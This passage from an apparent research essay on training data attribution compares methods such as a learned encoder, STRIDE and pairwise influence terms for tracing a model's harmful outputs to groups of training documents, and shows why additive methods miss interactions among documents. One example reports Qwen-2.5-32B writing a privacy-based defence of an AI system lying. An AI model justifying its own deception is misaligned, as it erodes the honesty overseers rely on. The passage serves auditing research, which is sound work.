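The most scalable recent methods give up some or all of the ability to detect interactions. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small text encoder to predict the effect of a group of documents, using data from 10,000 fine-tuning runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 examples each. On four other datasets, the encoder's predictions averaged 26.2 on a scale where 100 means a perfect ranking of the real effects, compared with 18.5 for the best gradient-based method. The encoder also processes examples nearly a hundred times faster.

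Sun and colleagues criticise summing the scores of single documents. Their method gives more weight to the documents most relevant to the test question, which makes the group's score a weighted average of the documents' own scores. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so two documents that each score near zero will also score near zero together. An average also doesn't grow with the number of documents, so the method is a poor fit for the thousand answers about medicines.

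In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) traced predictions back to pretraining data, for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters and about 11.4 million training examples. They learned 1,000 small adjustments to one model's activations, each imitating the effect of further training on a different subset of the data, which avoided retraining on each one. For each test question, they measured how each adjustment changed the model's prediction, then looked for a small set of examples that would explain all 1,000 changes.

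This works because only a few examples matter much for any one prediction. If k of n examples matter, the method needs on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, or about 617 when k is 50 and n is 11.4 million. The method was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives and predicted the effects of subsets more accurately.

However, it assumes that the examples' effects are additive. Training the adjustments also penalises any departure from additivity, which could erase an interaction before the search begins.

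In one example, Qwen-2.5-32B was asked to justify an AI system's lying and wrote a defence based on privacy. This answer was attributed to a combination of journalism about sentient AI and policy documents on data rights. But an additive method can only show that both kinds of document scored highly. Finding out whether the answer needed both would take a two-by-two test.

### What remains out of reach

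The pairwise term fails when a harm needs three documents. Suppose f = θ₁θ₂θ₃ and each document raises one parameter from 0 to 1. At the start, the slopes and the curvature are all zero, so the estimated harm is 0 when the actual harm is 1. After training, the estimates for removing all three are also wrong:

- the simple sum gives −3
- the pairwise term adds 3, for a total of 0
- the actual effect is −1

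The more sophisticated estimate would tell the auditor that removing all three documents achieves nothing.

An auditor who already suspects a particular group can avoid this problem by shifting the parameters by the estimated amount and measuring f directly instead of approximating it. Koh and colleagues did this with an estimate of the shift that takes more computation because it recalculates the curvature for each group, and their results were close to the actual effects in most of their tests. In an important case, retraining once without the group is safer still.

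Finding a group to suspect is harder. Basu and colleagues use optimisation to search for the most influential group, but their method needs a number for every pair of examples, and they tested it on 20,000 artificial points with a linear model. Heo and colleagues add one document at a time, which is fast but is not guaranteed to find the most influential group. If an auditor used their method to forecast the harm in the product example, A and B would both score zero at the first step. B's score would rise only after A was chosen, and A's score of zero would give no reason to choose it.

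Scoring every pair of documents is possible in principle. If 1,000 numbers describe each document's effect on the parameters, comparing all 500 billion pairs among a million documents takes about 500 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. But even if only one harmless pair in a million got a suspiciously high score, the auditor would have 500,000 false leads, and checking each one takes training runs. When the model has already learned the harm, it makes more sense to shortlist documents by their individual scores and compare pairs only within that list, although this can still miss redundant documents.

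All these methods also need someone to specify f. A developer can prepare for harms nobody has yet thought of by saving the results of calculations that take a lot of computing. Ilyas and colleagues used the same trained classifiers to analyse every test image, and Heo and colleagues reused each example's estimated effect on the parameters for all seven tasks. After that preparation, a new task took Heo and colleagues only 0.07 GPU-hours. An auditor who learns of a new harm could start tracing it quickly, but nobody would have known from the stored results to ask about that medicine.
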